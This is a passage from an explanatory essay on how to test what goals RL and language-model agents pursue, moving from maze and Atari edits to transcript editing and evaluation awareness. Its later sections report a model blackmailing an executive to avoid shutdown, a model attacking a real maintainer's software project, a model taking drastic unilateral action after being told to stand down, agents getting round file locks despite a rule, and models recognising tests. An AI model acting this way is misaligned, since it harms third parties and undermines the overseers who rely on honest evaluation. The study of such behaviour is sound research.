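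If a fraction b of trials break down, the probabilities of going right are

P(right | corner) = 0.95(1 − b) + 0.5b

P(right | cheese) = 0.05(1 − b) + 0.5b

The likelihood ratio, the first divided by the second, says how strongly a move to the right favours the corner.

| Share of trials that break down | P(right), corner-seeker | P(right), cheese-seeker | Likelihood ratio | Trials needed to match one trial without breakdowns |
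|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 1 |
| Half | 0.725 | 0.275 | 2.6 | about 6 |
| Nine in ten | 0.545 | 0.455 | 1.2 | about 160 |

The last column compares the average logarithm of the ratio when the mouse is a corner-seeker. It assumes that breakdowns are independent from one trial to the next, which is optimistic. If an edited picture makes the network break down, running the same maze a hundred more times will produce the same breakdown, so the tester also needs different mazes.

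The tester also needs to estimate b. In a test like Brown and Young's, the share of runs that reach neither object gives a rough estimate. It will be too low if an agent that has lost competence sometimes reaches an object by chance, and too high if a competent agent was pursuing neither.

### A habit that looks like a goal

A network that can't process an image properly may default to whichever move was rewarded most often in training. In a maze where the cheese was always at the top right, that move could well be "right", so the illustration's assumption that a broken mouse favours no direction may not hold.

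Suppose the mouse breaks down in half the trials and, when broken, goes right 95 per cent of the time. A cheese-seeker would then go right in half of all trials, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 2.6 to 1.9. A mouse with no goal left, only the habit of going right, goes right exactly as often as a competent corner-seeker, so the ratio between those two explanations is 1 and no number of trials at that junction will tell them apart. The same ambiguity remained in CoinRun when the agent kept pressing right after passing through the end wall.

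The solution is to reverse the directions. The tester picks a second maze where the walls force the route to the corner to start with a move left, while the route to the cheese starts with a move right.

| Explanation | P(right), first maze | P(right), second maze | P(right in the first, left in the second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the corner | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Seeks the cheese | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
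| Broken, no favourite direction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Habit of moving right | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Going right and then left now favours the corner over the habit by 19 to 1. It favours the corner over random choice by only 3.6 to 1, but three such pairs raise that ratio to about 47 to 1.

### Atari games made easier

Blüml and colleagues tried to rule out another explanation for poor play, that the edit made the game harder. Most of the HackAtari edits they used are meant to make a game easier, or at least no harder. They infer that an agent had been relying on a shortcut if it plays the edited game worse than the original while people play it as well as before.

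They tested six common kinds of deep learning agent on 32 variations of 17 games. The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames, and played 30 test games in each condition. The researchers also tested agents that receive extracted objects or simplified images of them instead of the ordinary screen. Every kind of agent did worse overall on the variations. IMPALA, a method that collects experience from many copies of the game at once, held up best among the six, but it still lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games in the human comparison.

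The table gives average scores before and after some of the edits, for IMPALA, for PPO and for people.

| Game and edit | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
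| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Ms Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Pong is the clearest case. The opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can tell roughly where the ball is by watching the paddle. That cue is useless once the opponent stands still. Five of the six kinds of agent then dropped to scores between −13 and −18, compared with about −21 for random moves. A saliency map would not have revealed this reliance on the opponent's paddle, because it highlights the ball and both paddles.

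The drop is good evidence that these agents used the opponent's paddle, but weaker evidence about their goal. An agent whose goal is to return the ball, and which uses the opponent's paddle to locate it, will miss once that paddle's position stops predicting the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues describe the agents as having learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, which would be a proxy goal. A tester can't tell from the score which explanation is right, but could check whether the agent keeps its paddle level with the motionless opponent, moves to where it wrongly predicts the ball will be, or moves at random.

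### What the human comparison shows

The comparison with people covers 15 games, with one edit each. Blüml and colleagues kept 128 of the 160 people who completed the study, excluding those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, then played the edited version for 15 minutes. Scores rose on the edited version in 13 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the edit replaces two banks with police cars, and more sharply in Ms Pac-Man.

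People always played the edited game last, after at least 25 minutes of practice. No group played the original game twice, which would have shown how much of the gain came from practice. The sample information page in the paper's appendix also describes the edit ("All cars are stopped"). The agents had neither advantage, since they did not learn during the test.

The measure of change also flatters beginners. It subtracts the score of a random player and then divides by the original margin:

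change = [(edited − random) − (original − random)] / |original − random|

In Pong, random play scores about −20.6 with or without the edit. After the edit, people's scores rose from 5.4 to 8.4 points above random, a gain of 55 per cent, while PPO's fell from 38.6 to 5.6 points above random, a loss of 85 per cent. But people started so close to random play that they had little room to get worse, and in the edited game they scored only about 3 points more than PPO.

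The agents' drops in performance are still real, but a change that makes the game easier for people does not necessarily make it easier for every agent that learned the game properly. People already know that a parked car is harmless, while a network that has only seen moving cars has had no chance to learn it.

### Could one policy play both games well?

For a test to be fair evidence of an agent's goal, some single policy should be optimal in all the training and test tasks. Irpan and Song (2019) argue for this condition in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*. Changing the background of a level satisfies it, because the best moves stay the same. Changing gravity in a robot simulator may not. If the robot receives only the positions and speeds of its joints at one moment, the same input requires one action under weak gravity and another under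 strong gravity, so a policy that responds only to the current input has to be wrong in one of the two cases. In *Recent RL Papers I've Worked On*, Irpan says that if the dynamics change, the policy should be able to observe the change.

Swapping the controls in the corridor breaks this rule because the picture doesn't show the swap, so an agent's failure there provides no evidence about its goal.

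By this standard Pong is a fair test. The agents receive four frames at a time, so they can detect that the opponent is not moving, and a policy that tracks the ball should do well in both versions. Two of the agents trained on simplified images came close, scoring 18 and 19 points in the original game and 12 in the edited one, even though they had never seen the edited game either.

River Raid looks like a less fair test. One edit lets the player shoot only when an obstacle is unavoidable and awards points for dodging enemies instead. Nothing in the description of the edit suggests that this change is visible on screen. If the best action for the same picture is to shoot in one version and dodge in the other, no policy without memory can be optimal in both. PPO's score fell from 16,186 to 933, but I don't know how to infer the agent's goal from that score.

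Kangaroo meets the condition but is still a poor test. The manual's goal is for a mother kangaroo to reach her joey, yet Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys leads to scores 4.5 times higher. Removing the monkeys therefore removes most of what the agent had learned to do for reward. A single policy could punch monkeys when there are any and climb to the joey when there are none, but training gave the agent little reason to learn the second part. Irpan and Song warn that even when one policy is best everywhere, a policy that is best in training need not be best in the test. A score of 0 without monkeys is consistent with both an agent that learned to punch monkeys for reward and one that has lost its competence in the changed game.

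### Controls that separate the explanations

Training a second agent on the edited game shows whether the game is learnable. Delfosse and colleagues did this with PPO agents, using a shorter training period of 10 million frames.

| Game and edit | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the edit | Trained and tested on the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
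| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Ms Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three games, agents trained on the edited version with this training method could earn plenty of reward. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, even agents trained on the edited version scored nothing, so the zeros in the middle column are not evidence of a shortcut. Amidar's benchmark agents provided the same check. This control is limited because two separate agents can each master one version of a game even when no single policy could play both versions well.

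A tester can see how easily an agent loses competence by making an edit unrelated to its goal, such as a colour change. When Blüml and colleagues turned all the bricks in Breakout red, PPO scored 413 instead of 391. When they turned the paddle and ball red, it scored 4. That drop is better explained by a loss of competence than by a goal that depends on the ball's colour. In River Raid, all five kinds of agent tested scored between 234 and 721 points after a colour change, while random moves earned about 1,476. A tester who moved a goal object and changed its colour at the same time could easily mistake such a loss of competence for a change of goal.

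Making the same edit in steps shows how large a change it takes for the agent to start failing. In Space Invaders, Blüml and colleagues moved the shields to the right by one pixel and then by three. The score of DQN, an agent trained by deep Q-learning, fell from 4,173 to 1,314 and then to 475. IMPALA's fell from 11,514 to 10,415 and then to 8,252. Two more pixels are unlikely to give an agent a new goal, so DQN's falling score looks like a growing loss of competence. However, a gradual change does not always mean a loss of competence. The maze mouse also became less likely to go for the cheese as the cheese moved away from the corner, but it often went competently to the corner instead. The tester therefore has to record where the agent goes at each step, as well as its score.

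Reversed placements help for the reason given in the maze example, but interpreting them also requires a record of what the agent did. In Fishing Derby, two players compete to catch fish, and one edit swaps the fish on the player's side with those on the opponent's. IMPALA's score fell from 34 to 27, while PPO's fell from 41 to −98. PPO may have kept dropping its line where the fish used to be, which would suggest that its goal was a location, or it may have stopped fishing. A record of its hook's position would show which of these happened.

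## What changes when the agent remembers its past?

An agent that acts only on the current image can't notice that a tester has just changed the game. An agent with memory might notice, because its current observation can contradict earlier ones. For such an agent, the tester has to classify the whole history of observations and actions rather than a single state.

### Possible and impossible histories

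Suppose the agent receives observations o₁, o₂, …, oₜ and takes actions a₁, a₂, …, aₜ₋₁ between them. Given those actions, the probability of the observations is a sum over every path of states that could lie behind them:

P(o₁…oₜ | a₁…aₜ₋₁) = Σ P(s₁) · O(o₁ | s₁) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · O(o₂ | s₂) · … · O(oₜ | sₜ)

Here P(s₁) is the probability that a game starts in state s₁, and T is the probability that the rules lead from one state to the next. A history is *possible* if the sum is greater than zero, which means that at least one path from a permitted start fits the whole history.

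A history can be impossible even if every state in it is reachable. In the corridor, suppose the agent is in cell 1 without the key, steps right, and next receives a picture of itself in cell 4 with the key and an open door. Both pictures occur in every winning game, but no single step leads from one to the other.

If a tester instead starts a game in cell 3 with no key and an open door, the history could not occur in a game that starts in cell 1, but every step in it obeys the rules. It becomes possible if the tester permits that start. A history with a jump in the middle of a game stays impossible whichever starts are permitted, because the jump breaks the rules.

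### A teleported enemy

Many Atari agents have a very short memory. The network of Witty and colleagues, for example, receives the current frame of Amidar and the previous three. Suppose a tester pauses the game and moves an enemy across the board. The new frame looks like ordinary Amidar, but the three older frames show the enemy somewhere else. Amidar's enemies move at a constant speed along a fixed track, so these four frames could never occur in a row during normal play. If the network estimates an enemy's speed by comparing frames, the result will be a speed that did not occur in training. If the agent then freezes, the tester can't tell whether the enemy's new position or its apparent speed is responsible.

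The contradiction affects three decisions, because the stack contains three old frames after the edit, then two, then one. These first decisions would otherwise be the most informative about the agent's response to the edit. To avoid the contradiction, the tester can go back three steps, make the edit there, and run the simulator forward with the agent's recorded moves before letting it choose again. Witty and colleagues avoided the problem by making all their changes to the board before play began. If a tester moves an enemy at every step of a running game, as Atrey and colleagues did, the contradiction persists unless the tester also redraws the older frames.

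### Memory without a fixed length

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers m from one step to the next and updates it with each observation:

mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, oₜ)

An old observation can therefore affect the agent's behaviour indefinitely. Suppose the corridor's picture doesn't show the key. A recurrent agent walks through cell 2, picks up the key and reaches cell 3, where the tester deletes the key from the state. The agent keeps walking into the closed door. In every possible history, an agent that has passed through cell 2 has the key, so going right is the best choice given its observations. A tester who looked only at the current state might wrongly conclude that the agent always moves right. Atrey and colleagues expect their method to work poorly for repeated edits with recurrent agents, because such agents can memorise.

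One remedy is to make the edit at the start of an episode, when the memory still has its initial values. This works well for moving a piece of cheese. A tester can also start a game from a state that normally occurs mid-game. The agent's history is then consistent with the state, but the situation is still unfamiliar because no training episode started there.

Another option is to let the agent play on in the edited world until its memory reflects that world. If the influence of an old observation shrank by 10 per cent at each step, it would take 22 steps to fall below a tenth of its original strength. But networks may not forget at a steady rate, and training may reward them for remembering. In the Frozen T-Maze, for instance, the agent needs to remember the colour of the signal until it reaches a goal. To check whether the old memory still affects the agent's choices, a tester can give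 the same observations to two copies of the network, one with the old memory and one with a blank memory, and wait until they give similar probabilities for each move. But by then the agent may have left the state the tester wanted to examine.

The tester can also reach the altered state through actions, using random moves, a human player or another agent, so that each frame follows from the last. The tester should run the recorded observations through the agent's network before the agent takes control. Otherwise, the agent will start mid-game with no memory of how the game began. The recording may also contain moves the agent would never have chosen, which matters if its network takes past moves as input, as KataGo's does.

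### When the observation is a transcript

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents that can edit files, run programs and browse the web. Such an agent's observation is a transcript containing its instructions, its earlier messages and reasoning, and its tool calls and their results. The state includes the files, accounts and websites that the tools can reach. The model works from the transcript each time it writes, so a tester who edits the transcript also edits the agent's memory of the session, but an edited line can still contradict the rest of the transcript.

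| Edit | Is the history possible? | Could the model have written the new text? |
|---|---|---|
| Altered tool result | Only if some state would return it and it fits the other results | Not applicable, because the tool writes it |
| Inserted action | Yes, if the later results fit the action | Perhaps not |
| Rewritten reasoning | Yes, if the later actions are unchanged, because reasoning alone does not change the files or websites | Perhaps not |
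| Rewritten summary of earlier work | Only if some earlier session could have gone that way | Perhaps not |

The last column needs a threshold. A language model typically gives almost any text some tiny probability, so excluding only text with zero probability would exclude almost nothing. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have produced the new text at that point, and *off-policy* otherwise.

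In one of the scenarios Macar and colleagues used to compare the two, a model works as a company's email assistant. It learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and it sometimes blackmails him. They inserted sentences into the model's reasoning that expressed ideas such as doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some by hand and took others from different models or from other runs of the same model. For the on-policy version, they had the model continue its own reasoning several times from the chosen point and kept the continuations that had the intended meaning.

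The off-policy sentences had almost no effect on how often the model resorted to blackmail. The resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The immediate effects were more alike, with the model's plan shifting after 62 to 65 per cent of the off-policy sentences and 67 per cent of the resampled ones. Macar and colleagues observe that models often ignored off-policy sentences or soon overrode them. A tester who used only handwritten sentences could wrongly conclude that doubt does not influence the decision. The content of the resampled sentences may also have suited the situation better, so the difference may not be entirely due to the model having written them itself.

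A model can undo an edit by writing the deleted idea again a few lines later, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea no longer came back. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them barely affected the final decision. Sentences that set out a plan affected it more. This is evidence that self-preservation was not the models' goal, even where their reasoning mentioned it, but the researchers caution that written reasoning may not match what happens inside the network.

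### Can a model tell that someone edited its past?

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models about harmless preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way in seven rewordings. They then inserted text, presented as the model's own, that argued for the other option. When the inserted text was reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 moved back towards its usual preference 48.6 per cent of the time. When asked afterwards, it identified 9 to 35 per cent of the opposing insertions as foreign, depending on where they appeared, and never identified its own text as foreign.

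Recognising an insertion and resisting it were almost unrelated across models (correlation 0.08). A foreign writing style mainly affected whether a model disowned the text, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether it resisted. An agent that returns to its old course after a tester inserts an action may have a stable goal, or it may be reacting to text it would not have written.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues also inserted text that argued for the option the model already preferred. A goal test can use a similar control by replacing a line of the transcript with someone else's paraphrase of it. If the agent's behaviour changes, the cause is the wording rather than the meaning.

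This control is useful even if the model never mentions the edit. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its predictions for the next word over more alternatives. Models trained as assistants had three to four times lower entropy on their own text than on other text. In a comparison of replies to the same questions, each of five large assistant models had its lowest entropy on its own replies, while a model without assistant training showed almost no such difference. The effect was also essentially absent in the smallest assistant models, with about 2 billion parameters. An inserted line may therefore make an agent's next action more variable regardless of the line's content.

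Testing software can also leave clues. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues describe a program that added hidden tags to replayed messages. Removing the tags changed how often models disowned those messages.

### Recognising a test

A model may recognise that it is in a test even if nobody has edited its past. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which ones came from tests. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) reports that the best score in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. In its own study of 12 models, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source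 developers scored highest in its family. These scores measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked, not how often it considers the question unprompted.

A history that could occur in real use can still reveal that the agent is being tested. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's sessions are tests, and a certain kind of scene is 1,000 times as common in tests as in real use. Then about 91 per cent of the sessions with that scene are tests. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) suggests that this problem may be unavoidable for many high-stakes tasks, because models probably don't yet do such work in real use.

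Recognition changes what a goal test measures, because the agent's behaviour may now depend on how it expects a test to work. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual, while one that thinks it is in a simulation may behave worse because it expects nobody to get hurt.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues examined both possibilities in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), after an incident at the UK AI Security Institute. During a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project maintained by a real person outside the exercise. It called the people it was attacking "personas". A mistaken belief could explain the attack if the model wanted only to complete the exercise and thought the maintainer was part of it.

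The researchers tested this explanation by editing the model's history. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their transcript with a summary, and the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. They checked that the additions were compatible with one another and simulated all the tool results so nobody could be harmed. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

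These results are strong evidence that missing information was not the cause. But while working, the model still sometimes wrote that the maintainer was simulated, so its answers to direct questions may not show what it relied on during the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that a drive to complete the task biased its reasoning. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

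The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, and the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent. Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while newer Anthropic models mentioned this far more often. The researchers therefore can't say whether the newer models have better goals or are better at recognising tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32 per cent of runs but wrote in 89 per cent that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave better when it takes the results to be real.

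A low overall rate of misconduct can hide a higher rate in the runs where the model doesn't recognise the test. Suppose a model recognises the test in 80 per cent of runs and never misbehaves in those. If it misbehaves in 1 per cent of all runs, it misbehaves in 5 per cent of the runs where it doesn't recognise the test.

### Comparing realistic and unrealistic tests

One check is to make the test more realistic and see whether the behaviour changes. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, using Petri, a tool in which one language model plays the user and simulates the tool results for another. In the realistic version, a copy of the tested model criticised each of the simulator's proposed actions and chose the most lifelike one. They then asked the tested model to compare test transcripts with real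 ones. A model that couldn't tell them apart would judge the test more realistic in 50 per cent of pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 26 per cent, up from 10 per cent, and GPT-5.5 in 6 per cent, up from 1 per cent.

Concerning behaviour increased in three of the four models and decreased in GPT-5.5. Recognition alone can't explain these changes, because the realistic tests also contained different situations. In the ordinary tests, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, after it found evidence of wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down, and had no one to turn to. That combination didn't occur in the realistic tests. They also replaced blunt harmful requests with subtler ones hidden in routine work, which Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to carry out. In Atrey and colleagues' terms, this is a fat-hand edit, because making the tests more realistic also changed the models'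 tasks.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also held the task fixed by starting each test with the first message from one of 50 real coding sessions. When they used either of their two main techniques alone, Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 still judged the test more realistic than the original session less than 20 per cent of the time. The simulated surroundings were recognisable even when the task was ordinary.

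Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, instead began with part of a real coding session and had a simulator continue it. The same model served as simulator and judge. When comparing transcripts with other, real ones, it rated the continued sessions more realistic in 42 per cent of comparisons, the original sessions in 43 per cent, and tests that a simulator wrote from scratch in 29 per cent.

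In one of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the agent had to change a file that was locked against editing. Three models tried to get round the lock in 87 to 94 per cent of runs. They may have ignored a restriction, or they may have taken the lock for a fault and tried to repair it. Lim and Neo then added a project rule against editing locked files or changing their permissions. Two of the models stopped trying to get round the lock altogether, which fits the second explanation, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13 of 100 runs.

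Claude generated the opening of every session, and none of the three tested models was a Claude model. Each therefore continued a possible history that another model had generated. Lim and Neo didn't measure whether the tested models detected this.
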